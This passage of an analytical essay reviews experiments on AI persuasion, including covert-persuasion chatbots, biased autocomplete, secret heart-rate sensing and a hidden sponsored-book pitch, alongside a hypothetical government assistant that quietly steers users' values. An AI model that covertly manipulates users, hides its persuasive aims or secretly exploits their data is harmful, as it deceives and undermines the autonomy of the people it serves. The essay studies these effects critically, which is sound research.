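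The claims also became less accurate as their number increased. Under the information instruction, 62% of that model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up increased its inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. The inaccuracies may appear because a model that has to make 25 factual claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

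In a 2026 comparison of newer models, however, Chen and colleagues found that the same information instruction gave no overall advantage. In their second experiment, the instruction helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 a little, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations tended to move people more when the model urged them to do something, such as call a representative. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference.

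They also found that people changed their views less in conversations where the model challenged or rebutted them. Reactance would explain this, but so would stubborn participants giving the model more to rebut. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of rebuttal, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

The methods with the best evidence behind them, dense factual argument and calls to action, are also the most conspicuous. Someone who asked the government's assistant for help with a moving plan would notice if it made 25 claims about the benefits of tradition. To stay unobtrusive, the assistant would have to rely on methods that these experiments either did not test or found weaker. An open campaign for tradition couldn't count on facts either, since evidence tends to change people's beliefs much more than their values.

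### Whether opponents dig in

People who disagree with an AI have the most reason to feel pushed by it, so a backfire effect should be easiest to find among them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, in which everyone was given a message or conversation that opposed their own view. On average, participants moved toward the AI's position, as in the other studies.

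| Experiments | Who disagreed with the AI | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People who initially opposed its position | 15.2 points closer to it |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Supporters of the other candidate | Preference moved toward the AI's candidate |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | Everyone | 12 to 19 percentage points more people took its side, depending on the model |
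| Argyle and colleagues | Everyone | Mostly 2.5 to 4 points closer to it |

The researchers measured different things, so the figures in the last column are not comparable, but the effects are all in the same direction. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed changed their views more than the average participant, perhaps because they had more room to change.

Conspiracy believers are a harder test, because many conspiracy theories treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that short conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in such theories. Facts appear to have mattered there too. The participants started out disagreeing with the AI about something they may have believed for years, yet their belief usually weakened rather than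 strengthened.

These averages don't show how the strongest opponents responded. Hackenburg and colleagues report one figure for everyone who disagreed, which could hide a small group that moved the other way. Chen and colleagues also pooled people who disagreed mildly with people who disagreed strongly. Argyle and colleagues came closer to looking for backfire. They scored movement away from the AI's position as negative because earlier researchers had reported such reactions. But they split participants by which side they started on, not by how strongly they felt.

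Furious participants might also have left before anyone could record their reaction, but there can't have been many, since fewer than 4% of the British participants dropped out after being assigned to a group. A backfire effect strong enough to matter would have to be concentrated in a small minority.

People could also resist an AI that argues against their candidate by becoming more determined to vote. Lin and colleagues found no sign of this in the United States. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI were about as likely to vote as before.

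In the Canadian results, Carney supporters who were already certain to vote became 1.2 points less certain after talking to the pro-Carney AI. This is probably regression to the mean rather than backfire, since nobody can score above 100%.

### What personal data adds

If AI persuasion works without being hidden, its advantage might come from personalization instead, as Susser and colleagues expected. Some experiments seem to support this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 outperformed humans in live debates when it had basic demographic information about its opponent.

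Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from personalization, although they tried harder to produce one. Their simplest method gave the model a participant's initial rating and written reasons, much as Costello's conspiracy dialogues did. They also trained models on conversations that included personal data. In their most elaborate method, one model wrote at least 12 possible replies and another picked the one it predicted would best persuade the participant, given their age, gender, education, politics and several other characteristics.

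Averaged over all the methods, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%. No method added more than 1 point. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear difference between a single generic message and one that GPT-4 had adapted to the participant's characteristics and beliefs. Their experiments, with about 1,800 people each, could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so this result isn't evidence against a gain as small as 0.43 points. The two sets of results are therefore consistent with each other, but Salvi's result still needs explaining.

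Salvi's and Hackenburg's results may differ partly because they come from different comparisons. The best-known finding from Salvi and his colleagues compares GPT-4, given personal data, with human debaters, so its size depends on how well those humans argued as well as on what the data added. Hackenburg's 0.43 points is the difference between AI persuasion with and without personal data. Smaller experiments also produce noisier estimates, and surprisingly large estimates are more likely to become well known.

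Researchers have also measured different outcomes. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) reported that people found AI-written political messages more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to give more money to politicians who used matching messages. The increase was modest, about $2 out of $100 for a typical difference in how liberal participants were.

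But people can admire a message without changing their minds, as Hui Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. A message might score well because it flatters what somebody already believes.

Personalization helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose a chatbot can defend tradition by talking about family or about local history. The family argument would move half of its users 10 points and the history argument would move them 8, while the other half would respond the opposite way. Giving everyone the same argument would move users 9 points on average, and always picking the better argument for each user would move them 10. If the chatbot's data lets it pick correctly 70% of the time, the average would be 9.4.

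Now suppose people differ much more, so that each would move 16 points after one argument and 2 after the other. The generic chatbot still gains 9 points, but the one that picks the more effective argument for each person 70% of the time gains 11.8.

The small benefit of personalization in the British experiments suggests that people respond similarly to the same arguments. That agrees with Coppock's finding that political information moves most people by similar amounts. It could also mean that age, education and party are poor guides to which argument will work on someone.

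A chatbot can also adapt to a person during a conversation, without any prior data on them. In one conversation that Chen and colleagues published, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI designed to "discuss and persuade", then asks a participant why they oppose lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The participant mentions cost and a shortage of places, and the chatbot addresses both, so knowing the participant's age in advance would hardly have helped.

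This may be one reason why, in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues, however, found that conversations did no better than single messages. They used an older model and shorter conversations, which might explain the different result.

Personalization may still matter for getting supporters to vote. In Poland, Lin and colleagues compared their usual AI, which personalized its arguments, with a version that did not. They detected no difference in the effect on which candidate people chose. But the personalized AI made supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski more likely to vote, and that effect disappeared without personalization. They found no such benefit among supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, and they made many comparisons, so the Trzaskowski result could be due to chance.

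These studies are a fairly crude test of what Susser and colleagues feared. An assistant could learn much more from a year of someone's messages about work, illness and family than from a list of demographic facts and a paragraph of reasons. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that harder-to-obtain information might work better. Still, the kinds of personalization tested so far add little, and anyone who claims that personalization is the main danger has to explain why.

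### A chatbot that monitored heart rate

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a more intimate kind of personalization. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors and each held four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. In each conversation, the chatbot argued against one of the participant's opinions on a subject such as education or social media.

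In one of the first two conversations, the AI secretly received data on how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size varied during each exchange. It was instructed to infer the participant's state, choose a tone to suit that state, and never mention the signals. The headset looked and felt the same in both conversations.

On average, participants rated the conversation with secret sensing 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the one without it. The researchers then told them about the sensing, and each had two more conversations, one with sensing and one without. Across all four, opinions moved toward the chatbot in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot on a seven-point scale in conversations with sensing, but with so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere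 from 0.06 to 1.07.

This is a much larger relative gain than Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that the chatbot detected people's feelings. When the researchers switched off the sensing, they removed both the data and the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The instruction may explain some of the gain by changing how the chatbot talked. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. Perhaps people find a chatbot more persuasive when it asks fewer questions. A better comparison would keep the instruction but give the chatbot another person's heartbeat data.

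The participants were aged 18 to 40, were recruited through university channels and mostly spoke Mandarin in the conversations, so the result may not hold for other people.

Wei and colleagues found that in 12 of 93 conversations, the participant ended up further from the chatbot's position, six times with sensing and six times without. If the hidden data had worked by helping the chatbot avoid provoking people, one might expect fewer such cases with sensing. But 12 cases are too few to tell, and the study had no comparison group that went without a conversation.

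### From opinions to actions

Nearly all of these experiments measure only what people say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether people would sign real petitions. They recruited 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom and assigned each to one of several petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs on farms. An AI model tried to persuade them to sign, but was instructed not to reveal this purpose. A control group instead discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with an AI. To sign afterward, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

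The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, the share who directed a small charity payment to the organization behind the petition also rose by 6.1 points.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only .05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment. It was .18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, which could easily be chance. Giving people information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others increased signing most, by 23.7 points.

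The experiment could have missed a moderate relationship, because it tested only eight strategies and all of them worked fairly well. But other results also suggest little connection between opinion change and signing. Strategies that people felt they learned more from changed their opinions more (a correlation of .87 in the first experiment), but perceived learning did not predict signing. Opinions also changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did.

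Election campaigners distinguish between persuading voters and mobilizing supporters. Because of this difference, even a very large experiment on opinions can be a poor guide to what an AI can get people to do. Facts may also matter much less when the aim is action, which weakens the case that they are the main source of AI's influence.

Of the political experiments, the one by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to covert influence because the AI concealed its purpose. But they didn't test a version in which the AI declared its purpose, so we can't tell whether concealment produced any of the extra signatures. People who already support a cause may not feel that an AI threatens their freedom by suggesting they act on their views, even if it is open about its purpose.

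For the government that wants young adults to value tradition, mobilization could be the easier route. Its assistant could focus on users who already feel torn about leaving and encourage them to act on their wish to stay, rather than try to win over people who love novelty. Turning down a job abroad is a much bigger step than signing a petition, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to do it. But if one did, those users might show no change in a survey of their values.

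## Do people notice hidden AI influence?

Someone who signs a petition after chatting with an AI may never suspect that it was steering her toward signing, and without that suspicion she would feel no reactance. Two research teams, one studying writing assistants and the other shopping, exposed people to a biased AI and then asked whether they had noticed anything. Most people in both studies said no.

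### Biased autocomplete

The Cornell researchers who proposed the idea of latent persuasion first tested it with the question "Is social media good for society?" According to AIhub, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph in answer. Those whose AI writing assistant was biased for or against social media were twice as likely to agree with that bias in their paragraph as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

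*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, as Dolan describes it, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second used an editor in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 kept suggesting phrases of about 24 words, always in favor of the tests, which they could insert with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete.

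Everyone then rated their opinion of standardized testing on a five-point scale, in a question mixed in with others on different topics to disguise the study's purpose. People who had used the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be about 11 or 12 points. The nine-minute British conversations in which AI models argued for a position moved people 9.4 points, although the topics and questions were too different for a close comparison.

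Reading the list of arguments shifted attitudes less than using the autocomplete did, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the shift. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the researchers wrote more cautiously that the added information does not fully explain the influence. People may also have paid more attention to an argument that appeared just as they needed one than to a list they read beforehand.

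In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. People who used the assistant shifted toward its position, while those who wrote unaided did not change their views.

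About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

It isn't surprising that people didn't notice their opinions changing, since the shift was only half a point and they couldn't know what they would have thought if they had written unaided. It matters more for reactance that they didn't see the suggestions as biased, because people rarely feel pushed by advice they consider balanced. But some of those who called the suggestions balanced may have noticed the slant and agreed with it.

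The researchers also warned some people about the bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterward. Neither group shifted any less, so the shift didn't depend on keeping the bias secret. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation, and warnings have reduced AI persuasion in some other experiments. She wonders whether people need to see the warning beside each suggestion, as they decide whether to use it.

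### How writing a view could change it

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what happens while people write with an opinionated assistant. They interviewed 19 people right after a writing session, using a replay to help them remember it, and analyzed records of 1,291 sessions.

Writers normally think of something to say and then look for the words. With autocomplete, a suggestion appears whenever the writer pauses, often before she has finished thinking. She then decides whether she agrees with it and, if so, builds on it. Topics that the AI had suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The AI may not have caused all of this, because it bases its suggestions on what the writer has just typed and may suggest topics she was going to cover anyway.

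The writers in this study felt fully in control because they could always edit the final text. That feeling probably helps explain why they didn't resist. They could reject any sentence, but they didn't notice that the suggestions also influenced which sentences they considered.

Williams-Ceci lists three ways writing could then change an attitude. Suppose a woman is using the regional government's assistant to write to her sister about a job abroad. She types "I keep thinking about", the assistant suggests "everything I'd miss if I left", and she presses tab to accept it.

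- *Cognitive dissonance.* She feels uneasy about having written something she only half believes, so she brings her belief into line with it.
- *Self-perception.* She reads the letter back and concludes that she must care a lot about staying.
- *Biased scanning.* Finishing the letter makes her search her memory for things she would miss, so these come to mind first when somebody asks what she wants.

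The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, but biased scanning most easily explains one result. About 30% of people in the standardized testing experiment accepted none of the AI's words, and Dolan reports that their views shifted too. Reading a suggestion can bring an argument to mind even if the reader doesn't use it. Biased scanning would also explain why a warning afterward came too late, since people had already thought of the argument.

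This evidence is not strong. Williams-Ceci writes that attitudes shifted "even including" people who accepted none of the suggestions, which may mean only that the average shifted when they were included. People who refused the suggestions may also have put the same ideas in their own words.

The mechanism matters because it affects how long the change would last. A change may fade within days if it comes from an argument that is on someone's mind, but it could last much longer if it comes from a conclusion about what kind of person they are. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues measured only short-term effects.

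### Suggestions with no persuader behind them

An assistant can also influence people without anyone intending it to. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half had autocomplete from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers didn't tell the model to favor anything Western, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

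Indian participants mostly typed past the suggestions that obviously didn't fit. None of them ended up writing about the first celebrity the model offered, who was almost always Western. Their choices changed only slightly:

| Choice by Indian participants | Without AI (24 people) | With AI (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi as favorite food | 0 | 3 |
| Christmas as favorite festival | 3 | 5 |
| An Indian public figure | 13 | 16 |

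Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The effect on style was clearer. The researchers trained a simple computer model to classify essay writers as Indian or American. Its accuracy was 90.6% for essays written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails, which didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's nationality, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Always answering "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the emails written with AI.

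For example, in the essays about Diwali, one person writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI help, called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a description general enough to fit Thanksgiving as well.

Some convergence was inevitable, because the same model wrote about half of the average Indian participant's text and 42% of the average American's. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared Indians who used AI with Americans who didn't, and Americans who used AI with Indians who didn't. AI moved Indians toward Americans' natural style more than it moved Americans toward Indians'. Both effects were small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty, because the researchers paired every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic and treated thousands of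 overlapping pairs as separate observations.

This experiment did not ask people what they had noticed, but their behavior suggests that changes in content are easier to notice than changes in style. It is much easier for someone who loves Shah Rukh Khan to see that Sylvester Stallone is the wrong answer than to see that an email has become a little more American.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI when they are shown its supposed values. In the study, 149 Indians and Americans did writing tasks with AI support, and some of them saw a chart of the AI's values based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the essay that came from the AI by an average of 20%.

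Perhaps the chart worked because it gave people specific information, whereas people in the Cornell study were warned only that the AI was biased. But the two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used, and using less of it may not protect people's opinions if suggestions can influence even those who don't accept them. Most of the suggestions were also neutral on the values in the chart, so people may just have become warier of the AI in general.

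### Selling books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied choices instead of opinions. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to pick one title from a catalog of 5,495 to receive after the study. They had randomly labeled as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

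Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. There were four versions of the chatbot:

- The neutral version showed the sponsored book first but described every book evenhandedly.
- The persuasive version pushed the sponsored book hard, with instructions never to reveal that it was doing so.
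- The labeled version also pushed hard, but each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label, and people knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books.
- The discreet version pushed the sponsored book while trying not to arouse suspicion.

Afterward, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias, and asked those who said yes which books the system had favored. A person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

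| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labeled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Discreet chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. Fewer than a quarter of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias, and some of them were probably guessing, since about 11% of people reported bias even when there was no sales talk. Those who did notice the persuasive chatbot's bias identified which books it favored with 80% accuracy.

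People didn't seem to mind the sales talk either. They rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral one. Brehm's theory predicts this for people who perceive no threat, although the survey didn't ask about anger or pressure.

The labeled chatbot came with a warning and visible labels, yet 60% of people said they had noticed no bias. Some must have overlooked the labels. Others may have thought that an advertisement marked as an advertisement isn't biased. A survey question about bias can therefore miss people who knew that a chatbot was selling them something. Knowing didn't protect them much either, as the labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

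### What discretion costs

The discreet chatbot was harder to detect but much less persuasive. It raised sponsored choices 14 points above the neutral chatbot's level, compared with 34 points for the persuasive chatbot, so its effect was about 60% smaller.

Salvi and colleagues examined the conversations to find out why. The persuasive chatbot praised sponsored books enthusiastically and tied them to the customer's tastes, while it described other books flatly or added caveats. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. The discreet chatbot wrote 29 more, tailored its pitch less and disparaged the alternatives less. Statistically, such differences in wording account for more than 90% of the gap in sales. The researchers didn't randomly assign these techniques, so they can't be sure which ones mattered, but disparaging the other books predicted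 sales better than praising the sponsored one. An assistant could influence values in a similar way, for example by describing a job abroad accurately but without enthusiasm.

The discreet chatbot's loss of persuasiveness may be partly due to its instructions, which told it to keep all the descriptions similar in length. This ruled out one of the persuasive chatbot's main habits. Better instructions or a newer model might reduce the loss.

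The fairer comparison of open and hidden persuasion is between the labeled chatbot and the discreet one, which ran side by side. The labeled chatbot outsold the discreet one by 15 points, so a seller would have done better to admit the sales pitch than to tone it down. The fall from 61% with the persuasive chatbot to 41% with the discreet one doesn't show the effect of hiding persuasion, because both hid the sponsorship. The persuasive chatbot also belonged to a separate experiment a few weeks earlier.

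Discretion might still be worthwhile for someone who badly wants to avoid discovery. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one led to 34 more sponsored choices per 100 people, and about 12 more people per 100 noticed bias. The discreet one led to 14 more sponsored choices, and about 4 more people noticed. Both gained roughly three choices for every extra person who noticed, although the figure for the discreet chatbot is very uncertain. On these numbers, fewer people noticed the discreet chatbot's bias mainly because it persuaded less. If a government's assistant had a million users, an extra 4 in 100 would still be 40,000 more people who suspected bias.

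However, these were single sessions in a study that typically took 11 minutes. Even if the government's assistant had only a weak effect on any given day, its effects could add up over a year. Repetition might also give users more chances to notice the pattern.

### After the debriefing

Before learning the purpose of the experiment, participants could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between the versions, so people valued the books they had been talked into about as much as others valued theirs. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again.

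The share of people who kept their book fell by 5.2 percentage points in both the persuasive and discreet chatbot groups, 5.0 in the labeled chatbot group, 3.2 in the neutral chatbot group and 1.2 in the search page group. These figures slightly understate the reaction, because people who had already taken the dollar had no book to give up. Of the 152 people who had kept their book after talking to the persuasive chatbot, 26 (17%) later gave it up, compared with 10 of the 133 (8%) who had kept theirs after using the search page.

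Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance to manipulation, but it is weak evidence for that. They didn't measure anger or whether people felt their freedom was threatened, and a calm reader might also think less of a book on learning that the chatbot had praised it for commercial reasons. The reaction also wasn't stronger when there was more deception. People who had seen labels from the start gave up their books as often as people who had seen none. The drop was 3.2 points for the neutral chatbot, which had made no sales pitch, and 5.2 for the persuasive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

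The researchers suggest that the debriefing told people more than the labels had, since it presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation. That is plausible, but the drop may then partly reflect how the debriefing described the experiment. The experiment also couldn't have detected a backfire effect, because participants couldn't swap their book for another one. Taking the dollar shows that someone no longer wanted the book enough to keep it, not that they had turned against the chatbot's recommendation. More than four in five of those who had kept a book after the persuasive chatbot's pitch still kept it once they knew.

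### What a book or an email says about values

The book experiment was not designed to change anyone's values, and it probably didn't. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, the chatbot might promote a war novel to one person and a romance to the next. Someone who asked for historical fiction and chose a sponsored historical novel got what she wanted, and her priorities could have stayed the same. To test whether a chatbot can change values, researchers would have to sponsor only books that celebrate, for example, family and tradition, and then measure readers' value priorities some weeks later.

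Writing style may be closer to values. Agarwal and colleagues chose the email to a boss because they expected it to bring out values, and they worry that Western-style suggestions could make people write too directly or informally for workplaces that expect deference. But someone who accepts an informal opening line from autocomplete may still respect her boss just as much. The suggestion changes what she expresses, and her colleagues may misjudge her values as a result.

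The researchers' data could give a first look at whether values themselves changed. After the writing tasks, all participants filled in a short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. The researchers used it to confirm that the Indian and American participants differed, and found differences on eight of the ten values. Because the autocomplete was assigned at random, a simple test would be to compare the answers of Indians who wrote with it and those who wrote without it. With only 60 people, though, the test could detect only a very large change, which would be astonishing after four short writing tasks.

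The autocomplete experiments come closest to showing a change in values, because people's views on the death penalty or felons' voting rights reflect their values to some degree. But a half-point shift on one policy could come from a new argument about that policy, with no change in how much a person cares about security or equality. The self-perception explanation suggests how AI suggestions could eventually change values too. A woman who accepts suggested sentences about missing her family every time she writes a letter, day after day for a year, might come to see those letters as evidence that she puts family first.

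## Can conversations with AI change values?

Psychologists have tried to change people's values in the laboratory for decades, and in 2026 several teams tested whether a chatbot can do it. Nobody has run a year-long experiment on whether an AI's suggestions change what people value.

### Changing values without a chatbot

Adults' values change mostly with major life changes, such as becoming a parent, emigrating or living through a war. Experimenters can also change them, at least temporarily. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to make people attach more or less importance to particular values. Most worked, with average effects ranging from small to medium. Psychologists usually express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A medium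 effect is about 0.5, which means a random person from the treated group would outscore a random person from the comparison group about 64% of the time.

*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) tested the best-known intervention, a 30-minute set of exercises meant to make students attach more importance to helping people. The students read evidence that people are more helpful than most of us think, checked off helpful things they had done, described one of them, and then wrote an essay to persuade others that helping matters. A control group did similar exercises about personality. Russo and colleagues report an effect size of 0.53 right afterward and, in another of the experiments, 0.43 after four weeks. The second figure is rough because only 58 students took part in the four-week experiment.

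The students could see which value the exercises favored and supplied many of the arguments themselves, which may be why they didn't resist. Most people also already approve of helping others, and most of the experiments in the review promoted similarly popular values. Students who have just written an essay praising kindness also know which answers will look good on the next questionnaire, so their answers may not reflect a real change in values.

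Greg Maio and colleagues tested an approach closer to what the regional government wants. They showed students a made-up ranking in which their peers put certain values first, then asked them to read an essay about those values and explain why their peers might hold them. For one group, the values were security, conformity and tradition. Overall, students came to rate the promoted values as more important and the opposing ones as less important.

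Open attacks on a value can work too. In two experiments by Kevin Blankenship and Duane Wegener, students who read a message attacking equality became less favorable to it than students who didn't, which is the opposite of a backfire effect. Maio's explanation is that people pick up widely shared values without argument, so they have few reasons ready when somebody challenges them. In a study he ran with Mark Bernard and James Olson, students who had practiced arguing for or against equality held on to it better when they later read an attack on it. If that is right, a persuader who starts an open debate about tradition, unlike a quiet one, gives people practice in defending whatever they prefer to it.

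The weak point of this research is that only two of the 25 experiments followed people up for weeks or months. In the longer one, in Japan, people rated many values as more important right after thinking about how it would feel to live by them. Three months later, the increase remained only for social justice, social order and protecting the environment. Russo and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mainly about temporary change. They also warn that journals may have rejected experiments that failed to change values.

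In a model by Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin, a cue such as a song can automatically raise a value's importance, but the effect fades unless the cue is repeated or the person consciously reconsiders her priorities. Psychologists find it hard to bring students back to a laboratory every day for a year, but an AI assistant could repeat a cue that often to someone who uses it daily.

### Verdicts, priorities and values

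Suppose the woman with the job offer abroad talks it over with the government's assistant. She might reach a different verdict about whether to go. Her momentary priorities might change, so that family weighs more heavily against career while she is deciding. Or a lasting value might change, so that family still matters more to her next spring, when she is making unrelated choices, such as how to vote or where to spend a holiday.

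A person's decision can change without a change in their values. For example, a woman could turn down a job because an AI assistant convinced her that the rent would use up the raise, while still caring about family exactly as much as before. To show that a lasting value had changed, researchers would have to question her weeks later about topics the conversation didn't cover.

### A chatbot that took the other side

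Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight mildly shocking scenes, such as a father requiring his son to become a pilot like him, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each scene was from 1 to 9, then talked for five minutes with a chatbot running on ByteDance's Doubao model. They spoke in Chinese, and the experimenter was someone who didn't understand it, so that nobody would feel judged.

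After four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, it aimed to lower it by bringing up the person's motives, the pressure they were under or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, it aimed to raise it by bringing up foreseeable harm or neglected duties. Its instructions described it as a coach with a "neutral position" and told it to ask questions, avoid accusations and never reveal which way it was trying to move the rating. After the other four scenes, a neutral chatbot discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

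| Conversation | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first and last rows cover the 47 people who came back after two weeks. The middle row covers only 26, because many people never gave a rating below 5. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values and that the effect lasted and grew. They contrast this with earlier research in which people stopped conforming to other people's opinions after about three days.

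### How the starting score can mislead

The chatbot used each person's first rating to decide whether to try to raise or lower it. Regression to the mean would move ratings the same way, so it could be mistaken for persuasion in both directions.

Suppose, for example, that everyone's settled rating of the teacher with the ruler is 5, but on any given day half of them say 3 and half say 7. If they are asked again after five minutes, they remember their answer and repeat it. After two weeks they have forgotten it, so they again say 3 or 7 at random. The chatbot lowers ratings by one point among people who said 7, and this effect then wears off completely.

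| Group | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said 7, persuasive chat | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Said 7, neutral chat | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Everyone with a neutral chat | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The middle row is the right comparison, and it shows that none of the chatbot's effect remained. Comparing the top row with the bottom row would wrongly suggest that the effect lasted and doubled.

The main analysis by Teng and colleagues compares the top row with the bottom one, because their control average mixes high and low ratings. In their supplement, they answer the objection by splitting the control ratings at 5. Ratings changed immediately after the persuasive chats, but not after neutral chats with similar starting scores. The immediate effect is therefore probably real, although the result for leniency is barely statistically significant (p = .045).

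The two-week result is less convincing. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, the control group's high ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not. The gap between the groups was therefore narrowing, which means the chatbot's effect on leniency was shrinking, although Teng and colleagues read the result as proof that the persuasion lasted. Measuring how much of the effect remained would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, which they don't report. The effect on strictness was larger to begin with, and its change over the two weeks was not statistically significant, but that test included about 20 people.

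The neutral chats also don't rule out another explanation. Someone who spends five minutes discussing the case of the ruler may see both sides and rate it closer to the middle, whichever side the chatbot argues. A better control would be a chatbot that discussed the same case evenhandedly.

Any lasting change was in how participants judged specific scenes. They rated the same eight scenes each time, so we can't tell whether they had become more lenient in general. Their views on how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently. Teng and colleagues reasonably point out that their chatbot wasn't told to target punishment, but if participants' basic moral values had changed, their views on punishment would probably have changed too, without separate persuasion.

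### Liking a chatbot and seeing through it

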